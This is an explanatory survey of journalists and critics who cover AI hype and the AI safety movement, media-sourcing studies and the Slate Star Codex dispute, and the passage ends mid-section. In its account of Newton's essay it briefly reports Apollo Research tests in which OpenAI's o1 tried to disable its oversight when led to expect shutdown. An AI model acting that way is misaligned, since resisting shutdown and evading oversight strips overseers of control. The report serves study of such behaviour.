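# Critical Media Coverage of AI Hype and AI Risk Movements

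## The critics, their outlets and the movements they cover

Critical coverage of artificial intelligence comes from a loose group of reporters, newsletter writers, podcasters and academics who approach the AI industry as adversaries. Most publish through small outlets that they own or that their readers pay for. They report on how AI products affect people, what AI companies earn and spend, and how far the products fall short of the companies' promises. Many also cover the researchers, nonprofits and donors who believe that AI could wipe out humanity. The critics tend to think this belief is mistaken, convenient for the industry, or both. It is hard to cover the industry and these believers separately because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI and also employ people who warn about it.

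### The vocabulary

The critics most often write against AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. Most of the disputed claims concern generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, and especially the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Several companies expect them to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most mental work, and then to superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people. Hype about the future is hard to identify because a forecast can go beyond the evidence when someone makes it and still come true.

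Existential risk, or x-risk, here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who worry about it sometimes state a p(doom), their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe on that scale. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, nonprofits and donors who try to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Much of its money comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that directs donations and careers to where its members calculate they do the most good. Many effective altruists first focused on global poverty, but much of the movement has since concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe does more good. The largest EA-linked funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

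The rationalists are a neighboring community, online and in the San Francisco Bay Area, centered on the forum LessWrong and the blog Slate Star Codex. They try to reason in explicit probabilities and correct for their own biases, and they were arguing about AI catastrophe long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In 2020 the blog's author, Scott Alexander, told his readers that a New York Times reporter saw them as "an interesting gathering place for people in tech." Lewis-Kraus (2020) repeated the remark in an article on the blog. Accelerationists want AI developed fast and with little regulation. Some of them use the tag "e/acc," for effective accelerationism, a play on "effective altruism." Critics call people who expect catastrophe "doomers" and people who promote AI "boosters," and people given either label often resent it.

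Of these terms, "skeptic" causes the most confusion. *AI Risk Skepticism*, a LessWrong reference entry by Dakara and DavidW, defines it as the view that people overstate or misunderstand the dangers of AI systems' own behavior. Effective altruists use the word in much the same way. In the EA Forum's *AI skepticism* entry, it means doubt about arguments for catastrophic or existential risk. Journalists usually mean doubt about the technology itself or about the companies' claims for it. Several of the best-known critics are skeptics in only one of these senses.

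### The outlets

404 Media is the main example of a site owned by its reporters. Jason Koebler, Samantha Cole, Joseph Cox and Emanuel Maiberg started it in August 2023 after leaving Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, which had declared bankruptcy that year. Cole told the Columbia Journalism Review that the site was partly inspired by the bankruptcy filings, which showed executives collecting large bonuses while reporters scraped together freelance budgets. In the opening post on 404 Media, the founders blamed venture capital and heavy overheads for the failure of new media companies and proposed instead to "pay journalists to do journalism." The site was profitable within six months (Tameez, 2024, *Six months in, journalist-owned tech publication 404 Media is profitable*). In August 2026 Koebler wrote in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that the business was "extremely working." It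 is still a small operation; as of 2025, Maiberg answered the customer support email and Koebler packed the merchandise.

Several critics write their own newsletters. Brian Merchant, who wrote a book on the Luddites, the English workers who broke their employers' machines, went full time on Blood in the Machine after the Los Angeles Times laid him off. He writes about AI, labor and power. Ed Zitron's Where's Your Ed At concentrates on the finances of AI companies. By his own published count, it grew from about 47,000 recipients to about 88,500 during 2025, though he gives no figure for how many pay $70 a year for the premium edition. He also recorded more than 110 episodes of his podcast, Better Offline, that year. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University who sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016, writes Marcus on AI. Paris Marx writes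 Disconnect, a newsletter on Silicon Valley, and hosts the podcast Tech Won't Save Us.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, host the show Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Hanna directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The hosts critique AI promotion, and Hendrix (2023), in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, introduced them as aiming to separate "science from bloviation." Past targets include a book by the investor Reid Hoffman and the Zoom chief executive's idea of sending an AI "digital twin" to meetings. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *"AI" skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025), which promises help navigating "bullshit mountain," is typical of the show's tone.

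The New York Times, the Guardian and Politico have each investigated the rationalists or the donors behind AI safety work. They have lawyers, editors and audiences that no newsletter can match. The Times alone ended 2025 with 12.78 million subscribers, according to Press Gazette (2026). Some large outlets also work with smaller ones. WIRED republishes 404 Media's articles, and the two have begun to report some investigations together.

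The writers at the smaller outlets know each other well. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, lists most of those above as part of a "loose collective" and writes a paragraph on each in *Friends of the blog*. Merchant and Marx co-host the podcast System Crash. Bender and Hanna have had Merchant as a guest and have been interviewed by 404 Media. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow quotes Zitron at the front of a book and appears on Zitron's show. None of this is improper, and every field has similar networks, but because of these ties, readers should not count agreement among five of these writers as five separate confirmations.

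### What subscriptions buy

Access journalism is reporting that depends on a company's goodwill for interviews, previews and scoops. A reporter who writes a hostile story risks losing the company's next scoop to someone else. The critics blame this arrangement for much of what they dislike in technology news. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, Marx draws on the journalist Sam Harnett's account of how reporters covered companies like Uber in the 2010s. Harnett found that reporters adopted the industry's vocabulary, such as "sharing economy", and so let the companies set the terms of the debate over regulating them.

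Subscription income weakens companies' hold over the outlets that cover them. If readers fund an outlet, it loses only a quote and perhaps a preview when a company refuses to talk. The founders of 404 Media described themselves as "beholden to no one but our readers and colleagues." Subscriptions also pay for legal defense. When the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, subpoenaed the site for its sources on an article, its lawyer successfully fought the subpoena. 404 Media said the fight was expensive and credited subscribers with making it possible.

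Who pays an outlet explains little about its stance, though. Subscriptions make an adversarial stance affordable, but they don't produce one. Casey Newton, whom Zitron accuses of passing on Mark Zuckerberg's marketing to keep his access, also runs an independent newsletter, Platformer, with a paywall. Reader-funded outlets take other money too. 404 Media's *We Are Going to Be Okay* thanks DeleteMe, a service that removes personal information from the web, for helping to pay for the site's third-anniversary events, and Newton has run an advertisement for Incogni, which sells the same service.

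Paying subscribers also put pressure on writers. Presumably most people who pay for a newsletter that attacks AI already dislike AI, and a writer who told them a new model was rather good could lose some income. Read calls his subscribers a "steady, predictable validation machine" in *Four years of Read Max on Substack*. Looking back on 2025, Zitron wrote that "The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble" had raised his profile in a way he never expected. He published a second volume and a "Hater's Guide to NVIDIA" the same year. The technologist Anil Dash, quoted in Willison (2025), agrees with the substance of nearly all the common critiques of AI but complains that critics have turned them into "a competition about who can frame them in the most scathing way."

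This evidence is only suggestive. Read was expressing gratitude and Dash was discussing tactics, and neither remark shows that subscribers' fees influenced a particular story. Size may be the plainer constraint. Merchant has written of living at the whims of "platforms, patrons, and algorithms," and calls the subscription model "an unruly assemblage of boons and burdens" in Blood in the Machine's *How to win followers and influence people (to subscribe to your newsletter)*. Substack, the platform that hosts many such newsletters, keeps 10% of what subscribers pay. Even successful outlets can stop growing. Defector, a staff-owned sports and culture site, has 40,000 paying subscribers, but its growth has stalled, according to The Rebooting. One writer with a mailing list can read financial filings closely, but would struggle to fund a year-long investigation with three reporters and a libel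 lawyer.

### Three kinds of criticism

Some critics say that AI works badly. Marcus argues on technical grounds that language models are unreliable and that making them bigger will not produce AGI. Zitron makes a financial argument, that the industry is a bubble. Jon Bateman, interviewing Zitron for the Carnegie Endowment, rightly asked how far the two arguments depend on each other, since an excellent product can still lose money on every customer. Zitron tends to make both arguments at once. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's objection that Zitron doubts so many things together (that AI has uses, that the revenue figures are real, that anyone will finish the data centers) that he can no longer rank the doubts by plausibility.

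Other critics say that AI works well enough to hurt people now, and they may well see a more capable system as a worse one. 404 Media, for example, has reported on apps that make fake nudes and on police searches of an AI-enabled camera network. Doctorow makes a similar criticism with his idea of the "reverse centaur." Automation theory calls a person assisted by a machine a centaur, so a reverse centaur is a person driven by one. His examples, as he told Salon (2026), include workers at Uber and Amazon.

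Other critics attack the AI safety movement itself. They ask who funds it, what it wants from governments, and whether its warnings amount to advertising for the companies it warns about. Marx calls superintelligence a myth and thinks that accepting it steers regulation in directions the industry likes. The evidence for such charges comes more from grant records and lobbying disclosures than from product tests. Showing who paid for a warning can be important news, but it doesn't establish whether the warning is correct.

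The critics are harder to categorize than their arguments. Marcus doubts the technology but also wants a global treaty in place before AGI arrives. Doctorow wants to protect workers and to pop a bubble. A quarrel at the end of 2024 showed how much the critics object to being categorized.

### The quarrel over "fake and sucks"

On December 5, 2024, Newton, who wrote Platformer and co-hosted the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, criticized AI skeptics in a Platformer essay, *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He had just attended the Curve, a Berkeley conference for engineers, safety researchers, academics and people who had worked in government. He came away struck by a gap between "external" critics, who post on social networks and in newsletters, and "internal" ones, who build or study the models. He wrote that external critics think AI "is fake and sucks," while internal critics think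 it is "real and dangerous," and he sided with the internal critics.

He used "real" to mean "a genuine innovation that will likely sustain a large and profitable industry." As evidence, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure the following year. He also listed things AI had done in 2024, such as reproducing the lost voice of a patient with ALS and piecing together fragments of the Epic of Gilgamesh.

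To support the word "dangerous", he cited Amazon's security chief, who said attempted attacks had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. That figure covers attempts of every kind and does not isolate AI's share. He also cited tests of OpenAI's new model o1 by Apollo Research, an outside group. OpenAI reported the results in the model card, its published document on o1's safety. When the testers led o1 to believe that it would be shut down for acting on its goal, it tried to disable its oversight in 5% of cases.

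Newton's main complaint was that skeptics focus on what AI does badly while engineers keep extending what it can do. His example was Marcus, who had published prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's earlier models, failed to answer correctly. By 2023, GPT-4 could answer them all. Newton used Scott Alexander's description of the pattern: a critic finds a task the new model fails, declares that the task needs true intelligence, watches the next model do it, and finds a slightly harder task. Newton thought this skepticism offered phony comfort, because people who expect AI to collapse will not prepare for it to succeed.

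The replies came within days, and the easiest objection to check is about how Newton described Marcus's views. Newton set out the view that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, "if ever," and that language models will go the way of NFTs, the digital collectibles that crashed in 2022, and wrote that he had come to associate this view with Marcus. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus answered that he always says AGI will come, that he had told Newton so by email the day before, and that he expects language models to survive as one tool among several. Newton's own essay supports Marcus, because Newton later reports that Marcus believes powerful AI will arrive and concedes that he "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly."

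Marcus's other strong point is that the two camps' views are compatible. A system can be both overrated and dangerous, as when a model that often invents facts helps to choose military targets. Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, made the same argument and turned the charge of blindness back on the accusers, because someone who looks mainly at how many people use chatbots will overlook propaganda, insurance software and drones.

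David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University who generally admires Newton's reporting, gave the best example in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, which describes ShotSpotter, a system that is supposed to locate gunfire by sound. Early coverage assumed that the tool worked and focused on its threat to privacy. An audit in New York later found that it wasted officers' time, but by then police departments had spent millions on it. The objection succeeds because Newton's scheme leaves out products that do harm by failing.

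Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, objected to the head count. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), he proposed nine groups of skeptics, the last containing only one man.

| Riley's group | What its members hold | Some of the people he names |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | LLMs match patterns well but are weaker at reasoning and at new problems | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet |
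| Neuroscientists and linguists | Fluent language need not mean understanding | Tom McCoy, Ev Fedorenko |
| Critics of AI art and literature | Art and writing express something essential about being human | Ted Chiang, Jane Rosenzweig |
| Education skeptics | AI tempts students out of the effort that learning takes | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer |
| Scholars around DAIR | AI continues a long history of technology as a tool of oppression | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Abeba Birhane |
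| "Neo-Luddites" | The business model is rotten and so is the effect on labor | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant |
| Skeptics of AI doom | AI is useful and sometimes harmful, and will not kill everyone | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |
| Technical skeptics | It is worth finding out what the models can and cannot do | Simon Willison, Colin Fraser |
| Gary Marcus | Fits several of the groups above | Marcus |

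For each of the first eight groups, Riley asked whether its members think AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for seven and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites. When he pressed Newton on Bluesky to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton offered only Zitron and the newsletter Pivot to AI, both from the group Newton had described. Newton had therefore mistaken one real group of skeptics for all of them. Riley is a friend of Marcus and calls himself a member of the movement, and he admits that his list is incomplete. Willison (2024), who is on the list, wrote that "Technical AI Skeptic" sounded right to him.

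Ongweso complained that Newton's counts of users and dollars don't show why people use the products, what the money buys or whether the business can last. This objection is serious because Newton's own definition of "real" required a profitable industry, and he presented no profits. Marcus suspected that several of the achievements Newton listed came from special-purpose systems with little or no generative AI in them. If so, they fall outside Newton's argument, which he had said was only about generative AI. Marx wrote that many of the stories do not show what Newton suggests, but did not go through them.

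Marx's larger argument was about journalism. Newton had kept an open mind about cryptocurrency, which he later said he deeply regretted, and Marx saw the same deference to industry in coverage of AI. This is a fair reason to read Newton warily but a weak argument about AI, because a reporter can be wrong about one technology and right about the next. Marx also called AGI "little more than a sci-fi dream," citing mainly the history of earlier AI booms and doubt that generative AI will improve exponentially forever. But the safety movement's worry rarely depends on endless improvement. Marcus sides with Newton in considering the risks of superintelligence a legitimate concern, and wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about the pace of progress would justify preparing immediately.

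Marcus was largely wrong about the pace of AI progress. In his first reply, he listed causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning as weaknesses that nobody had come close to solving. In his second, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he argued that progress had slowed since 2022 and offered as one sign that Google's Gemini 2 had edged up from 34.3 to 35.1 on a benchmark. Models then improved quickly through 2025 and 2026, and mathematics became one of their strengths. He can still claim, more narrowly, to have been right that more data and computing power would not be enough by themselves, since o1 and its successors also relied on a new way of training models to reason. Karpf credited him with that point at the time.

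Karpf also conceded Newton's underlying complaint that skeptics keep announcing what AI cannot do and never admit how fast the list shrinks. But he pointed out that boosters had made wrong predictions too, including Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, and he proposed being less forgiving of wrong predictions that had more money and power behind them.

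## Whose voices AI news carries: findings from content studies

Content analysis can partly test the complaint about access journalism. Researchers collect articles, sort them (or the people in them) into categories, and report the shares. If reporters depend on AI companies, their articles should focus on company products and quote mainly company people. Media scholars have measured both since before ChatGPT. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, wrote as director of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism that industry sources tend to lead AI reporting, which "often takes claims at face value." The counts support the claim that industry sources lead the reporting much better than the claim that reporters often accept what they are told.

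### Who gets quoted

Later researchers often return to the count in Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), which covers eight months of AI articles in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, from phones and running shoes to sex robots, or about industry announcements and initiatives. A third of the distinct sources came from industry and 17% from academia. Elon Musk came up in 12% of the articles.

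*UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the study, misstates the one-third figure as the share of articles "based on industry sources." An article that quotes one executive and three professors has an industry source without being based on one. The 60% figure measures only what prompted an article, and a reporter can write a scathing piece about a product launch. Brennen and colleagues concluded that coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims, but that was their judgment from reading the articles. The figures are also dated, since they describe British news at a time when few readers had ever used a language model.

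A year later, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* examined which academics appear in AI news. It searched AI stories from 114 news outlets, going back to 1980, for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. Reporters returned to the same few people, most of whom were not among the field's most cited. The ten scholars mentioned most often in the news received 70% of the mentions in the United States and 76.9% in Britain, while the ten most cited by other academics received 3.6% and 7.5% respectively. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) misreports the study's best-known result by attributing the 70% share to the ten most cited scholars.

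Academics with an industry affiliation made up 16% of the 300 people but received 64.8% of the mentions and only 18.3% of the citations. Company publicity departments may partly explain their presence in the news. The institute also pointed out that companies hire academics who are already prominent, so fame could lead to the affiliation. The 64.8% is a share of the mentions of these 300 people, not of all the expert opinion in AI news.

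More recent figures for the industry's share are higher, although nobody has repeated the 2018 method. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The summary of her full study, *Selective Perspectives*, puts civil society groups at 6%. She also noticed that the Times described company insiders as "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert," though a few examples can't show how often this happens. Her article does not give the number of stories in the sample, and three months at one newspaper is thin evidence for her suggestion that the pattern probably holds across mainstream news. Nor does comparing her 67% with the British 33% show that industry's share has doubled, because the two studies differ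 in country, outlets and what they counted as a source.

Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) summarizes a report on 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets in 37 markets. Chief executives made up 43% of the leading groups of commentators. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI had a third of the coverage and Musk had 27%. Carma rated 57% of all coverage positive, and found that optimism spiked around model launches, conferences and investment announcements and then faded. These findings closely match the critics' account. But Carma sells media measurement to companies, and its summary does not explain how it decided that an article was positive.

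One of Carma's figures is some evidence against another argument critics make, that companies advertise their products by warning how dangerous they are. Anthropic, the company best known for such warnings, got 4% of company-level coverage in 2025, compared with 22% for OpenAI. This evidence is weak, because ChatGPT's far larger public presence may explain most of the gap, but it suggests that warnings were not an easy way to get attention that year.

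### From announcement to article

The British journalists whom the Reuters Institute interviewed in 2019 gave mostly mundane reasons why a company's account of its product ends up as the reporter's account. One received at least one email a day mentioning AI. Several at tabloids and online outlets had traffic targets, and a source who had already supplied a quick, usable quotation was a safer choice than a new one. A tabloid reporter described rewriting other outlets' stories, quotations included, as "bridging the line with stealing." A quotation supplied by a press office can reach many articles this way without any reporter making a phone call.

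In *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, a May 2024 segment of the public radio program *On the Media*, Loewinger followed several claims from company to audience. The clearest case is Devin, which the startup Cognition presented as an AI software engineer. Most of the public could not use it, so the evidence was Cognition's own videos of Devin completing tasks. WIRED and Bloomberg ran enthusiastic articles anyway, according to Julia Angwin, founder of the investigative outlet Proof News. Carl Brown, a programmer with 35 years' experience, then picked one video and did the task himself in 36 minutes. The video's timestamps, which any reporter watching closely could have seen, showed Devin taking more than six hours, some of which it spent fixing errors it had introduced.

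A demonstration of this kind influences press coverage because the company chooses the task, the recording and the moment of release, and reporters have to publish before anyone outside can try the product. Checks come later and reach fewer people. Television news carried OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. About a year later, Angwin said, an MIT researcher put the model at the 48th percentile. The percentiles differed largely because OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed before.

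Interviews can spread a false claim just as easily. In April 2023 Scott Pelley of *60 Minutes* told viewers that a Google program had adapted by itself to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know." Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's published documents listed Bengali text in the training data. Pelley's team could have found this with a search. The error made the system sound more mysterious, which helped Google and would have helped a story about AI's dangers just as much.

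Loewinger based the segment on Harnett's analysis of how reporters had covered Uber and similar companies, and two of the formats Harnett described also fit AI coverage well. One is the first-person review, in which the reporter tries the product and describes the experience. Marx, interviewed for the segment, cited Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with a chatbot that called itself Sydney as an example, and objected that Roose's New York Times article treated the chatbot as having intentions. Loewinger asked whether it was news in itself that a heavily funded chatbot was saying such outrageous things. Marx said it could be, but that the problem was the framing. The other format is the founder interview, in which an executive describes overcoming obstacles and the listener starts to root for the company.

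The segment would itself do poorly on a source count, because Loewinger interviewed Harnett, Marx and Angwin, who broadly agree, and none of the reporters whose work they criticized. The only rebuttal came secondhand, when Angwin said that a WIRED writer had answered an essay of hers by arguing that AI would improve and prove her wrong. The writer was right about the technology, since by late 2026 AI agents were often finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the articles about Devin had described a product as it stood in early 2024, and later progress by other systems does not make them accurate. Angwin's rule that journalists should "assess the present and the recent past" works well here, as long as reporters who follow it do not treat today's failures as permanent.

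### Extinction and other harms

Many critics also complain that talk of extinction crowds out discussion of the harm AI is already doing. Two groups of researchers have produced figures relevant to this complaint.

Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India, and extracted the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. Software labeled each sentence with the kinds of situation it described. For example, a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images gets the label "Warning," with the artists as speaker. The number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

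The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because those labels also cover sentences in which AI protects people, two of the researchers read 400 of the labeled sentences. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud. Vague threats, where the writer never explains what AI might do, roughly doubled as a share of the sample. Mentions of AGI stayed at about 1.9% of articles. The collection ends on May 31, 2023, a day after that year's best-known extinction warning was published, so it misses nearly all the coverage that followed.

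The study suggests that ChatGPT made industry's dominance of the debate worse, but its data don't establish this. The label for leadership became more common, but it covers presidents and legislators as well as chief executives, and the study did not record who was speaking.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) comes closest to a direct count of extinction stories. The researchers searched a global news database for English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024, kept those from recognized national outlets, and managed to download 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI, summarize each effect, and sort the summaries into categories. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms.

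| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance, mental health, lost creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material, hate speech | 8.29% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, misaligned AI | 7.24% |
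| Environmental | Energy and water use, emissions | 1.86% |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles collected. This suggests that it does not dominate AI news, at least on free websites. It was still nearly four times as common as environmental harm, which the critics often raise.

The exact figures are uncertain. Two authors labeled 1,060 summaries by hand and agreed with each other almost perfectly, but GPT-4o matched their labels with an F1 score of only 0.60. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are correct.) About 15% of the model's labels were plainly irrelevant. The paper therefore reports only the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases. An error of that size could move the 7.24% figure by a few points, but it could not plausibly close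 the gap with 50.6%.

A bigger problem is that the categories sort harms by kind, while the critics' complaint is about timing. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news coverage focuses more on tangible, present risks than on superintelligence. Yet their societal category includes forecasts that AI will take people's jobs and might destabilize the financial system. An article predicting mass unemployment in 2035 would count there, alongside one about a deepfake in last week's election. The critics' argument requires separate counts of harms that have happened and harms that are predicted, and none of these studies provides them.

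*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second paper by the same three authors, covers six countries. It is mostly not independent of the first, since it uses the same database, dates and filter for national outlets, and nearly identical keyword lists. The two papers also give matching results for a preliminary check on 300 articles, so their articles must overlap heavily. The classification is new, with seven broad categories from a risk list compiled at MIT, and GPT-4o did much better with them, scoring 0.90. Extinction falls under AI system safety and failures, which accounted for 20% of the American articles. That category also includes unreliable chatbots, so the 20% does not measure doom coverage alone.

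The second paper also compares coverage by politics, sorting 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets by the leaning that the website Media Bias/Fact Check assigns each outlet. Misuse by malicious actors featured in 43.1% of articles from outlets on the right and 36.2% from those on the left. Outlets on the right worried about governments using AI to push leftist ideas, while those on the left worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. In covering system failures, the left tended to report on chatbots' weak guardrails, while the right wrote about AI wiping out humanity. The 27-country study found a similar pattern, with existential risk in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones, though the overlap between the studies means this is hardly independent support. Most of the critics write from the left, and some of the extinction coverage they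 object to appears in outlets their readers probably never read.

Both groups left out paywalled articles. After narrowing their list to national outlets with a political rating, Allaham and colleagues lost about three-quarters of the remaining articles to paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded the New York Times and the Washington Post from the start. These samples suit a study of what most people can read for free, but they are a poor guide to what legislators and investors read, and extinction stories could be much more or much less common in that coverage. As of August 2026, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) still described the large-scale study of AI discourse as "relatively small."

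### Whether the claims were true, and who believed them

Source counts don't measure whether statements are true. A count would record the *60 Minutes* report as an interview with an industry executive, and would have done the same if Google's program really had learned Bengali without being taught. Industry's share of sources also rises when a reporter quotes a company in order to refute it, or quotes a company researcher on the dangers of the company's own models. Showing that coverage takes claims at face value requires checking the claims one at a time, as Brown did with Devin. That is slow work, and Brown and Mitchell each chose a claim that looked wrong, so their results provide little evidence of how often such claims are false.

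These researchers also don't establish how much industry sourcing would be too much. A reporter writing about a new model has to talk to the company that made it. A comparison with news about cars or medicines might show whether AI coverage is unusually deferential or typical of business news.

The effect of AI coverage on readers is mostly an assumption. Media scholars have good general evidence that coverage influences which issues people consider important, especially with technologies they know little about firsthand, but Ryazanov and Allaham and their colleagues studied articles, not audiences. Carma compared coverage with public opinion and found coverage more positive in a majority of markets. If that is right, many readers see the optimistic stories and discount them. Experiments in which different people read different headlines would be needed to find out what the stories change.

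## The New York Times on Slate Star Codex and the Guardian on Lightcone

Rationalists and effective altruists judge the press mostly by a few articles about themselves. Two that did much to make them distrustful are the New York Times profile of Slate Star Codex, published in February 2021, and the Guardian's June 2024 story on Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. Reporters at both papers drew conclusions about what a community believes from the people it associates with. The subjects had good reasons to complain, but their complaints answer less of each story than their defenders tend to think.

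### The deleted blog

Scott Alexander wrote Slate Star Codex under his real first and middle names, without his surname. In June 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the Times, told him about a planned article. Alexander (2020) expected it to be mostly positive, partly because the blog had been early to take the coronavirus seriously. But Metz had worked out his surname and intended to print it. Alexander took down all 1,557 posts and put up one explaining why.

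Alexander was a practicing psychiatrist, and he thought that patients who could read his opinions every day would be harder to treat. He had also received death threats. The Desk's *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow anonymity* (2020) repeated his account of a reader who had posed as an unhappy patient and contacted his clinic to try to get him fired. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the investor Paul Graham were early signatories of *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, a petition asking the Times to leave his name out. Eileen Murphy, a Times spokeswoman, said only that the paper aimed to give readers "all the accurate and relevant information we can."

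Alexander resumed blogging in January 2021, having quit his job and published his surname himself. In *Still Alive*, the post announcing his return, he apologized for giving the Times about a day's warning before deleting the blog, and for asking his readers to complain, which led them to send hundreds or thousands of emails to one editor's work inbox. He also admitted that anonymity made him feel "safe and comfortable" but "probably wasn't literally necessary to keep me alive."

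### Whether to print the name

*The Framers and the Framed*, an essay on the blog The Scholar's Stage, complained that people on all sides were conflating half a dozen questions. Whether the Times should have named Alexander is a separate question from whether its article was fair. The first question was open only in 2020, because he had revealed his name himself by the time the article appeared.

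In a March 2024 interview with a rationalist blogger, published as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, Metz explained why he had named Alexander. He first pointed to Alexander's influence, noting that OpenAI had mentioned the blog in its response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Metz argued that once someone is worth writing about, a newspaper withholds facts only for a very good reason, such as danger in a war zone. He had found the surname in less than five minutes, and he thought a newspaper that leaves out the obvious stops serving its purpose. Journalists who wrote to Alexander said that unmasking influential people is an old tradition in journalism, and mentioned the guesses about the identities of Deep Throat and Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin. A reader of the interview suggested another argument for naming Alexander, that patients can't easily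 judge the quality of therapy and may want to know what their psychiatrist publishes.

The five-minute argument applies to blog readers looking for Alexander's surname, but not to patients or employers who start with the surname and look for everything else. Alexander had left some older pages under his full name online so that casual searchers would find those and miss the blog. A Times article would have connected his surname to the blog for anyone who looked. He had reason to care about this, because in the early 2010s he had blogged under his full name, an interviewer for a job he badly wanted had questioned him about it, and he failed to get any training post that year.

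The paper's policy was also unclear. Four Times journalists wrote to Alexander offering to explain it, and each explained it differently. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* noted that the Times had recently honored similar requests. Jackson (2020), in *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, pointed out that its rules on anonymity were written mainly for people commenting on stories that were not about them. Friedman, in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, observed that the New Yorker published a long article on the dispute that July without using Alexander's surname.

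Jackson had reservations about Alexander's case. He compared it with that of NightJack, a British police blogger whom the London Times identified in 2009, and thought Alexander had the weaker claim to anonymity, since NightJack was revealing something about his profession while Alexander could have written his essays in any job. He also warned that Alexander's supporters had only his word for what the New York Times was planning. That warning was fair in June 2020, but Metz has since had the chance to explain what the surname would have added. When his interviewer asked what public interest it served, he answered that Alexander was influential. That is a good reason to write about Alexander, but Metz could have done so without the surname.

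### "Silicon Valley's Safe Space"

The Times published Metz's article a few weeks after Alexander's return. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) took the article's thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. Alexander replied almost at once with *Statement on New York Times Article*, in which he picked out four claims he considered misleading.

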